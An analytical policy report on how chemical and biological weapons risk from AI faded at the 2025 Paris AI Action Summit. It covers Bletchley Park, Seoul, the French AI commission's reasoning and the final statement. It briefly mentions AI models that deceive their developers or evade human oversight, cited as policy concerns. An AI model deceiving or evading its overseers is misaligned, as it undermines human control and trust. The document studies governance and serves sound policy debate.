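# How chemical and biological weapons risk lost prominence at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

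## What the Paris summit inherited from Bletchley Park and Seoul

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after the AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom held together on 21 and 22 May 2024. At both earlier meetings, governments said that among the most serious dangers of AI was that it might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The organisers in Paris gave the subject little attention, and the leaders' statement does not mention it. The United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign that statement.

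### Where the concern came from

Designing a medicine and designing a poison require much of the same knowledge, and arms-control specialists were discussing what AI might mean for this overlap before the first AI summit. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account of a 2021 conference, includes a talk about a company team that had adapted its drug-discovery software to search for nerve agents. The software proposed thousands of structures it rated as more toxic than VX, a known chemical weapon. Nobody made or tested the molecules, so according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, the episode showed how easily someone can redirect such software but not whether the molecules would be as toxic as predicted.

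Chatbots extended the worry from trained chemists to people with no training. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without a science background asked chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might obtain them. The exercise involved no laboratory work and could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine, but it gave officials a simple picture of the problem. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, argued more generally that language models may lower the barriers to misuse by giving more people access to existing knowledge.

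The search-engine question is about uplift, which is how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do without it. To measure uplift, researchers give one group an AI model and another group, for example, only the internet, then compare how well each performs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such studies are difficult for chemical and biological weapons because a realistic test could itself breach national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers mostly substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills.

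Companies and regulators use the term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for the risks from all four kinds of weapons of mass destruction. The AI debate is mostly about chemical and biological weapons because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the materials for radiological and nuclear weapons are much harder to get.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for Bletchley Park, defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Models at the frontier in 2023 are well behind it now. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts outside human control. It differs from misuse, in which a person with bad intentions controls the system, but the two often appear on the same agenda.

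### What Bletchley Park left behind

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper on the scope of the Bletchley Park meeting, focused it on two categories of risk: misuse, with biological attacks and cyberattacks as the leading examples, and loss of control. Officials left misinformation, bias and job losses to existing international bodies and national policy. The government also prepared a set of risk papers for the summit, one of which drew on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The prominence of weapons at the first summit was therefore largely the host's decision, and a later host could decide differently.

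The European Union and 28 countries, including China, France and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government. They wrote that they were "especially concerned" by risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the word "weapon". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains the chairs' notes on the eight roundtables, does mention weapons. According to the notes on the misuse roundtable, the best models of the day made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to do several things, including designing biological or chemical weapons. This was a modest claim in non-binding notes. Participants were more worried that later models would be more capable and easier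 to obtain.

The summit also produced some lasting machinery. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes three pieces of it:

- a scientific report on frontier AI, which the UK commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel from the participating countries
- the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body for testing models and researching their risks
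- an agreement between some of the countries and companies that governments would test new models before release.

Participants also raised bolder ideas but deferred them to the summits in South Korea and France. One was to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Another was to require developers to prove a model safe once it crosses a capability threshold.

### What Seoul added

Governments issued three texts in Seoul, but only one was more specific than what they had agreed at Bletchley Park. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity. They annexed a statement of intent on cooperation between national safety institutes, which aimed to create an international network. Neither of these two texts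 mentions chemical or biological weapons.

The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They tied this to existing law, namely the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, and Security Council Resolution 1540. The next paragraph of their statement deals with models that evade human oversight, so misuse and loss of control again appeared together. China, one of the two leading AI powers, did not sign the statement, which was the only summit text to refer explicitly to these weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials took part in the discussions.

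Leaders in Seoul had already signed a text without the word "weapons" nine months before the Paris summit in February 2025. It is fairer to compare the Paris text with the Seoul ministers' paragraph, or with the broader language about biotechnology and catastrophic harm from Bletchley Park.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that four more, two of them Chinese, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) covers "severe risks" in general but does not name CBRN weapons, and it lets each company choose which dangers to cover.

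### What was due in Paris

Between them, the governments and companies had scheduled three pieces of work to be ready for the summit in France, some more firmly than others.

- Company safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published document in which a company explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The signatories undertook to publish one by the Paris summit, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. This was voluntary, but it had a clear deadline and a product that anyone could check. The companies seem to have expected an audience as well: in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI looked forward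 to discussing his company's framework at the French summit.
- The full scientific report. Bengio's group had an interim version ready for Seoul. In the conclusion of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the group listed terrorism with the help of general-purpose AI among the worst possible outcomes. The ministers looked forward to the final version before Paris.
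- Proposals on risk thresholds. The ministers planned to identify, with companies and researchers, the level at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that level. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. An ambition to have proposals is a long way from a promise to agree on thresholds, and the ministers named nobody to write them.

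The network of safety institutes had no Paris deadline, and neither did the bolder ideas from Bletchley Park.

The scientific report arrived on time in January 2025. In a joint foreword, the French and British ministers responsible for AI described it as a foundation for the discussions in Paris. Bengio and 95 other experts wrote in the report that biological weapons had "taken centre stage in AI safety summits", and their evidence pointed to growing capability. Evaluators preferred plans by OpenAI's o1 model to plans by experts with a doctorate 72% of the time, and OpenAI raised its own rating of the biological risk from low to medium. This did not show that novices could carry out the plans. The experts acknowledged that OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and that nobody had published a test of how well novices perform laboratory work with a model's instructions.

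### What "fading" could mean, and what could explain it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He also described company presentations on safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Both observations can be true because a concern can fade in different ways. Organisers can give it fewer sessions, and governments can stop naming it in the texts they agree, or name it more vaguely. Work on it can also shrink anywhere in the world if governments and companies give it less money and fewer staff, or if rules about it lose legal force.

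A risk can have a place on a summit's programme, a mention in its texts, or money, staff and law behind it, and it can have one without the others. Bletchley Park held a roundtable devoted to misuse, but its declaration did not use the word "weapon". The Seoul ministers named chemical and biological weapons in a statement that carried no budget or penalties. Money, staff and law bear most directly on whether a model will help somebody with a weapon. Programmes and texts also matter, because a summit date gave the companies their deadline and the meetings brought in governments that have no testing institute of their own.

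If the concern did lose prominence in Paris, there are three broad explanations. Governments may have stopped believing in the risk or caring about it. Officials may have moved the issue from the summits to a security agency, a legislature or some other body. Or such bodies may already have been working on it before Paris and simply continued, in which case its loss from the summit would have had little effect on the people doing that work.

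A programme that began after February 2025 could be a sign that the concern moved elsewhere, but one that was already running cannot have come out of the Paris summit. A good deal was already in place, including AISI, which dates from November 2023, and the safety policies that seven leading companies published in the week before the Bletchley Park summit. Start dates can mislead, however, because an old institute may take on new duties, and legislators may have spent years drafting a law that they passed only after Paris.

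The reasons officials gave are a second kind of evidence. A minister's claim that the risk was exaggerated would suggest that the subject had been dropped, while a claim that it belonged with the security services would suggest that it had been moved. Silence supports neither explanation. The January report shows that the scientific evidence for the risk had not weakened by February 2025, so it gave no good reason to drop the subject. Evidence since then is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest laboratory trial of its kind, found that access to AI models did not help novices complete its main sequence of tasks. However, so few people in either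 group finished the sequence that the trial could not settle much, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Resources are the hardest evidence to dispute. If an official says a concern has moved to another body, but that body has no staff, budget or powers, the concern has in effect been dropped. An institute that removes "safety" from its name but keeps hiring biologists has not given up the subject.

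## How France set the agenda

The plans for the Paris summit grew out of a French inquiry that began before the Bletchley Park summit. In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, announced a commission on AI to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Philippe Aghion, an economist, chaired it with Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI. The commission's 15 members heard from more than 600 people and consulted about 7,000 others through an app, as the co-chairs told parliament in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024).

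### What the French AI commission concluded about weapons

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission delivered its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. The commission asked for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, with 1% set aside for governance, whether French, European or global.

They dealt with the dangers of AI in a short chapter called "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered no, but said France should stay vigilant. They classed biosecurity as a malicious-use risk and the idea of an AI that threatens humanity as a systemic risk. They wrote that generative AI did not appear to make "physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier than an online search", and repeated the point about biological weapons in a later chapter on open models.

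The commission cited a single study for both statements, a 2024 paper by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for RAND, an American research organisation. It was a red-team study of large-scale biological attacks, in which people played the attackers. It therefore offered little support for what the commission wrote about chemical weapons, and it could only cover models that existed by early 2024. The commission's view was still close to that of the misuse roundtable at Bletchley Park, whose participants had worried more about future models than existing ones. The commission also expected rapid progress, but it did not return to weapons in its chapter on future AI.

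The finding mattered for French policy because the commission used it to defend open models, which anyone can download and modify. If a model gives no more help than a search engine, publishing it gives no extra help to someone who wants a biological weapon. The commission concluded that open models posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones, and noted that users could bypass some of the safeguards in closed models. This reasoning fails once a model gives more help than a search engine, and the developer cannot then recall copies that people have already downloaded.

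The commission discussed the risk to humanity as a whole separately and called it "still hypothetical". The members wrote that this risk should not dominate policy, but that France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new risks early. A draft critique, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, argues that the commission disregarded the opinions of many AI experts without justifying this. That criticism fits the passage on existential risk better than the one on weapons, which at least cites a study.

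### From "safety" to "action"

Macron's office offered Bouverot the unpaid post of special envoy for the summit in early 2024, while she was still finishing the commission's report. She therefore both helped write France's assessment of AI risk and prepared the summit.

The commission had called the event "the AI summit". By July 2024 it was the AI Action Summit, and Bouverot explained the name in a podcast for the Washington AI Network (2024). She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so discourages people from taking the initiative. She preferred "action" because, after two summits, the public should see that governments were "not just meeting to meet". South Korea had already left "safety" out of the name of its summit.

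Two other positions she set out in the podcast mattered more for weapons risk than the name did. First, France would not seek new voluntary commitments from companies. It would take stock of the existing ones, then try to move to technical standards and have companies publish how they measured up against them. Otherwise, she said, people could only trust the companies or remain in the dark. This is a serious argument about safety that many critics of the companies would accept, but France's decision also meant that the summit would produce no new promises about any severe risk.

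Bouverot also wanted the results of most tests to be public, for example on privacy or on how well a model handles Spanish. She made an exception for national security testing, which she expected each country to keep to itself. She did not say what such testing covers, but a test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon is an obvious candidate. On this view, a summit of 100 countries would be the wrong place to discuss the subject, however serious the risk.

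She also doubted that the public would care for a meeting about "red teaming or frontier models", and wanted to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change. Her emphasis was the same on 5 February 2025, when she told French deputies in her opening statement (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025) that the summit would make AI more concrete through examples from health, industry, climate and education. She said it also had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She announced a foundation for AI in the public interest and a coalition for sustainable AI, but did not mention misuse or safety.

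### The five themes

Five thematic envoys worked under Bouverot, and each coordinated a "contact group" that met regularly from the summer of 2024. According to the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit press kit, more than 700 people took part. A steering committee met five times to give general direction. It included representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, as well as academics, companies and civil society. India, which co-chaired the summit, belonged to the committee and to all five groups.

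Each of the themes has a forerunner in what the commission had proposed for the summit or for global governance in March 2024.

| Theme in February 2025 | Envoy | Commission's proposal in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | An international fund of about €500 million a year, and a share of computing power for developing countries |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | An international project to assess the effects of AI on jobs |
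| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | International funding for shared resources, particularly data |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Common standards and evaluation methods for safety and security |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | A World AI Organization with power to set binding standards |

Safety had been the subject of the whole meeting at Bletchley Park, but in Paris it was part of one of five themes. Sessions ran in parallel, so a delegate at a session on jobs could miss a discussion of safety. The Paris meeting was also much larger. According to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Bletchley Park was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

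The Trust in AI theme covered safety along with information manipulation, ethics and discrimination. The organisers came closest to mentioning weapons when they wrote in the press kit that the summit's products would deal with the impact of AI on cyber security and with "the serious risks that could result from malicious use". They had introduced the themes with the promise that "No subject will be avoided", but they did not name chemical or biological weapons in this passage, in the descriptions of the other four themes or in the programme for the week.

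The week began on 6 February with two days of science at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, followed by a weekend of cultural events. On 10 February the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris, hosted a forum that the organisers described as "focused largely on solutions offered by artificial intelligence". The leaders met there the next day, while companies and investors gathered across the city at Station F, a start-up campus. The programme also included an emergency exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists were to work through several simulated crises, all of them about cyber security.

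Delegates could still raise chemical and biological misuse through the scientific report that Bengio's group had published in January, which covers biological weapons at length and was due for discussion under Trust in AI. However, the published programme had no session on chemical or biological misuse.

### Whether France rejected the risk or stopped discussing it

In an interview published shortly before the summit, Bouverot explained why the agenda did not mention AI systems that escape human control, saying there was "no evidence of that risk today". She was not referring to weapons. She added that the Bletchley Park summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT and similar tools were new.

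Neither comment was about chemical or biological weapons, and her reasoning does not apply to them, because a person can think loss of control is science fiction and still worry about misuse without contradiction.

The summit's programme is consistent with the commission's assessment of the risks a year earlier. The commission's members believed that AI opened up new possibilities for cyberattacks and disinformation, and the organisers promised specific work on both. The members did not believe that AI made weapons easier to produce than an online search did, and the organisers promised nothing specific on weapons. This does not prove that Poupard's group took its priorities from the commission, because cyberattacks and disinformation were already common and any group might have chosen them first.

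If the organisers relied on the commission's finding, they used old evidence, and the January report by Bengio's group had since pointed to growing capability. Bouverot said in the same interview that she wanted to work from "the level of scientific consensus". By that standard, biological misuse deserved a session at least as much as several subjects that received one, and more than loss of control, about which experts disagreed widely.

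She did not repeat the comparison with a search engine in the podcast or in her opening statement to the deputies, but she did not withdraw it either. Most plausibly, the commission settled the matter in March 2024 on evidence that was thin but respectable at the time, and the organisers then had little occasion to reopen it because the public argument was about existential risk. Her remark about national security testing suggests that she may also have regarded weapons as a matter for each country's own security officials. The organisers did not say so in the press kit, so it is difficult to tell whether they deliberately left weapons to those officials or simply omitted the subject.

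### The argument over the broader agenda

France had good reasons for widening the agenda, and the best of them don't depend on doubting the risk from weapons. Many countries had been left out of earlier efforts. According to the press kit, seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that wherever she went, she heard "a very loud and clear message" that people wanted computing power, data and practical training. She was referring to Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe. Few of these countries have a frontier AI company to regulate, so their governments can do little more than listen at a summit about frontier risks.

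The French Artificial Intelligence Commission also saw the concentration of power in a few technology companies as a systemic risk in its own right. It noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021, and that leading model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the same few companies for funding. Costly safety rules could make this concentration worse, since a large company can afford them more easily than a new one. Open models help counter it by letting smaller companies enter the market, outsiders inspect what a model does, and countries adapt models to their own languages and needs.

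Others thought governments had neglected harms already happening. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended the Bletchley Park summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, objected that talk of existential harm gave policymakers nothing specific to do. After the Paris summit, a commentary published by eTrade for all praised France for turning from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good, and for urging limits on market concentration.

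These objections apply more strongly to loss of control than to weapons. Chemical and biological attacks are not speculative in themselves, and governments have long-standing treaties against them, though it is uncertain how much a model adds to the risk. Governments can also take specific steps, such as testing models before release and asking developers for safeguards, as AISI had been doing since Bletchley Park.

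Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said that people concerned about safety believed it had been "downgraded". It looked to him like a signal to companies that France would not regulate them heavily. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, compared the event to "a French industry fair". Bengio, who was more sympathetic, said he fully embraced the aim of spreading the benefits of AI around the world, but wanted governments to take precautions against the most severe risks even before scientists agreed about them. He wrote afterwards that world leaders needed to take the major risks much more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* includes his comment and a similar one from Dario Amodei, the head of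 Anthropic, who wanted the risks of AI to be a central feature of the next summit.

The critics were mostly defending the other half of the Bletchley Park agenda, which concerned loss of human control. Bengio argued for precaution against that risk, and Russell cited evidence about models that deceive their developers. CSIS observed that even the frontier AI meetings outside the main hall emphasized loss of control. Chemical and biological misuse therefore had few advocates in this dispute, and Bouverot could answer most of her critics without discussing it.

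Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, suggested combining the two agendas by having countries commit to good safety practice in return for help with AI. He also wanted more companies, especially Chinese ones, to sign the Seoul commitments. His suggestion for combining the agendas weakens the idea that France had to choose between them. The programme had five themes and a week of events, so one session on weapons would have displaced very little.

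The French argument about access supports holding a summit session on chemical and biological weapons risk. Britain and the United States had institutes that could test a model for dangerous abilities. Bouverot said that people in countries without such an institute wonder what is going on behind closed doors. Those countries have the most to gain from hearing about the risk at a summit, because they cannot measure it themselves. If national security testing stays with each country, as Bouverot expected, their governments will have to rely on what others choose to tell them.

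### What commerce and geopolitics explain

Russell and Miotti suspected commercial motives, and plenty of evidence supports them. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in France, more than four times the public money that the commission had requested over five years. The United Arab Emirates was to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion of this for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield another €20 billion. The European Commission announced that it would mobilise €200 billion across the European Union.

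France also had a national champion to promote in Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds open models. Mistral was worth more than $6 billion, according to Hugo Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025). Neuillé writes that France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, arguing that it might put companies like Mistral out of business. Maddyness, a French start-up news site, reported that the government planned to showcase Mistral at the Grand Palais.

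Mistral had been close to the policy from the start. Gaël Varoquaux, a researcher on the AI commission, counted eight technology executives among its 15 members (*AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, 2024). One of the eight was Arthur Mensch, Mistral's founder. Another commission member was Cédric O, a former minister who had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*. The same guide describes Mensch and another member, Yann LeCun of Meta, as sceptical about catastrophic risk.

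Commercial interests explain the summit's tone well, and they help explain why France, which wanted to attract investors, would rather not open with nerve agents and pandemics. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the audience that the biggest risk "could be missing out". OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in building data centres than in safety.

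However, this does not fully explain the agenda. The themes were taking shape in March 2024 and the contact groups were at work by that summer, so the investment announcements of February 2025 cannot have caused them, although the hope of such investment may have. Mistral gained nothing obvious from a theme on workers' conditions or a coalition on energy use. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, although it failed to publish a framework in time for Paris. The study behind the commission's view of weapons came from an American research organisation with no stake in French start-ups, though the executives on the commission may have welcomed its result.

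Seven months before the summit, when France had already given less priority to the risks that dominated Bletchley Park, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace offered a geopolitical explanation in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024). He argued that France was resisting the "securitization" of AI by the United States and Britain, meaning its treatment as a matter of national security, which makes restrictions easier to justify. His example is an American executive order that required providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners used their services to train powerful models. The order's official purpose was to manage the risks from those models, but the French commission saw it as an attempt to slow down foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and entrench American dominance.

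Pouget connected this reaction to Macron's long-standing wish for a European "third way" between the United States and China. Before the summit, the president's office said it did not want "just a conversation between the US and China" and hoped to make other countries' voices heard, according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025).

This explains India's role as co-chair, the theme on global governance, the invitations to 100 countries, and France's habit of signing declarations about grave dangers while playing them down at home, none of which commerce explains. Neuillé points out that France and China issued a joint declaration in May 2024 that addressed safety and existential risks. This suggests that France objected less to the subject than to the United States and Britain leading on it.

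But a government can oppose American reporting rules and still want to discuss biological weapons. The Seoul ministers had tied chemical and biological misuse to international treaties, which no single power controls. The geopolitical account also explains the final weeks less well. In January 2025, President Trump repealed the executive order that had annoyed the commission, yet France kept its agenda. Neither account explains why the theme on trust gave specific attention to cyber security and disinformation but not to chemical and biological weapons. The commission's search-engine comparison is the only published French reasoning that would explain this difference.

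Pouget had warned that denying the British and American view of the risks would not be enough. The AI Act was going to regulate misuse of powerful models in France regardless of the summit, and French experts and the public were also uneasy. He advised the government to offer its own plan for dealing with the risks. A week before the summit, France announced a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, which Neuillé describes as the equivalent of a safety institute. That fits Bouverot's expectation that each country would do its own security testing. INESIA could study chemical and biological misuse for France, but it did not give the other governments at the summit a shared plan for dealing with it.

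## The summit statement and what it left out

The Élysée, the French president's office, published the leaders' text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February 2025. The statement has six numbered paragraphs and is non-binding.

### What the six paragraphs contain

The signatories began by calling the rapid development of AI a "major paradigm shift". They based their work on science, on policy standards and on "solutions", by which they mainly meant open AI models. In the second paragraph they asked for a more diverse AI industry and for help to developing countries. The third and longest paragraph sets out six priorities:

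- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation without market concentration
- uses of AI that benefit workers, labour markets and growth
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- closer international cooperation on governance.

The statement then lists three practical measures, none of which deals with misuse. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories on jobs.

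The fourth paragraph, on governance, lists safety with sustainable development, innovation, gender equality, linguistic diversity, intellectual property and other subjects. The signatories also repeated their commitment to a United Nations scientific panel on AI and a UN global dialogue on how to govern it.

Only the fifth paragraph is mainly about safety, and it is three sentences long. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. In diplomatic drafting, noting something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. They also promised to continue work on transparency and to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means protecting the public from false or manipulated information. The word "risk" appears nowhere else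 in the text.

The last paragraph lists upcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali and a forum on AI ethics in Thailand. The list does not include India's summit, the next in the series.

The statement contains nothing about chemical or biological weapons, biotechnology, misuse, catastrophic harm or cyberattacks, although the organisers had promised specific work on cyber security under the Trust in AI theme. The French AI commission's view was that AI made weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. That view may help explain the summit's agenda, but it explains the statement much less well, because the drafters left out almost every severe risk, not just weapons, and kept disinformation.

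The Paris statement builds less on the two earlier summits than the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) suggests. At Bletchley Park, governments had agreed that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" of AI or from problems of control. The Seoul ministers had hoped to propose, by the Paris summit, thresholds at which a model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this work as a key next step for the summits, but the Paris signatories neither reported on it nor set a new date.

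### The limit to civil uses, and the separate declaration on weapons

A footnote to the title restricts the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". For two reasons, this restriction does not explain why the statement omits chemical and biological weapons, even though most people think of weapons as a military matter.

The drafters wrote in the footnote that they were following "the approach of previous Summits". Even if the earlier summits had the same limit, ministers in Seoul still named chemical and biological weapons.

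The more basic reason is that the concern is about civilian AI. The feared attacker is a private person or group using a commercial chatbot or a drug-design program, not an army with its own system. Arms control specialists make the same distinction. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers military and civilian AI separately. Its civilian half discusses European rules on models that could lower the barriers to chemical or biological weapons, alongside the Paris summit. A cautious drafter might still have avoided the word "weapon" in a civilian text, but could have used the Bletchley Park wording about biotechnology, which many of the Paris signatories had already accepted.

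The summit did produce a text about weapons, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. According to *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, France's submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, the declaration's central promise is that a country will not let an autonomous weapon take a life-or-death decision entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This promise covers what armed forces do with their own systems. It does not apply to someone who asks a language model for help with a pathogen, so it does not make up for the omission in the leaders' statement.

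Fewer countries supported this declaration than the main statement. The news summary *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* gives 26, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025), issued two weeks after the summit, gives 27. France later counted 28, so one or two countries may have joined late. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign this declaration either.

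French officials did write about chemical weapons in their submission to the UN, but as a problem that AI could help solve. They suggested that AI might predict unknown ways of synthesising a chemical weapon, and the ingredients needed, so that governments could recognise them and prevent the weapon's development. The same predictions would also be useful to an attacker. The officials warned that non-state groups could exploit off-the-shelf civil technology, but their section on risks does not name chemical or biological weapons.

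### How the text came about

European Union documents give the clearest dates for the statement's drafting. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission announced in November 2024 that it intended to endorse any statements from the summit. The member states authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. The Commission showed drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February.

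The member states then voted by written procedure (by correspondence, without a meeting). The vote opened on 5 February and, after two deadline extensions, closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Only Italy attached a statement, reserving its decision on joining the public interest platform because there were too few details about it.

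The Council's documents do not reproduce the comments governments made in January, so some may have asked for stronger language on severe risks. But none of the 27 voted against the text or put an objection on record over the omission. Only a few of them had taken part in the Bletchley Park declaration as individual countries.

While officials were still discussing drafts, several people passed a version dated 30 January to the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces it in full. Critics objected to this draft in the week before the summit, but leaders signed the same main text, except that "XX countries" had become "over 100 countries".

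One sentence differs between versions of the statement. The version dated 7 February, published in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), refers to "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". A group of 29 states and various companies and organisations produced the mapping, and Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months. The leaked draft and the final text instead have a vaguer sentence about taking note of discussions in other forums. Either the drafters added the reference to the mapping and then removed it, or two versions were circulating at once. If they added and removed it, they were still able to change a sentence days before the summit, and chose not to add one about severe risks.

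### What experts made of it

Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He complained that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Governments use testing to find out whether a model could help with a weapon, so this omission bears directly on chemical and biological misuse. Bradley also thought that the new American administration would have no interest in signing it, and that Britain should in that case consider refusing too.

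Most of the other critics worried about other dangers. Andrea Miotti of Control AI objected that the draft ignored superintelligent systems. An anonymous expert wanted governments to prepare for companies to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) within a few years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, complained that the draft "fails to even mention these risks", according to Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025). His institute urged countries not to sign. Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Catastrophic risk can include a deliberately started pandemic, but the public dispute over the text, like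 the earlier one over the agenda, was about AI escaping human control.

The AI analyst Peter Wildeford was an exception. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he argued that governments could not simply dismiss AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological warfare, and needed "evaluations, thresholds, and response plans". He was glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit statement.

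The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that also works on present-day harms, considered the text "not strong enough" and regretted the absence of the safety commitments made at earlier summits, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025). Nick Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" but wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

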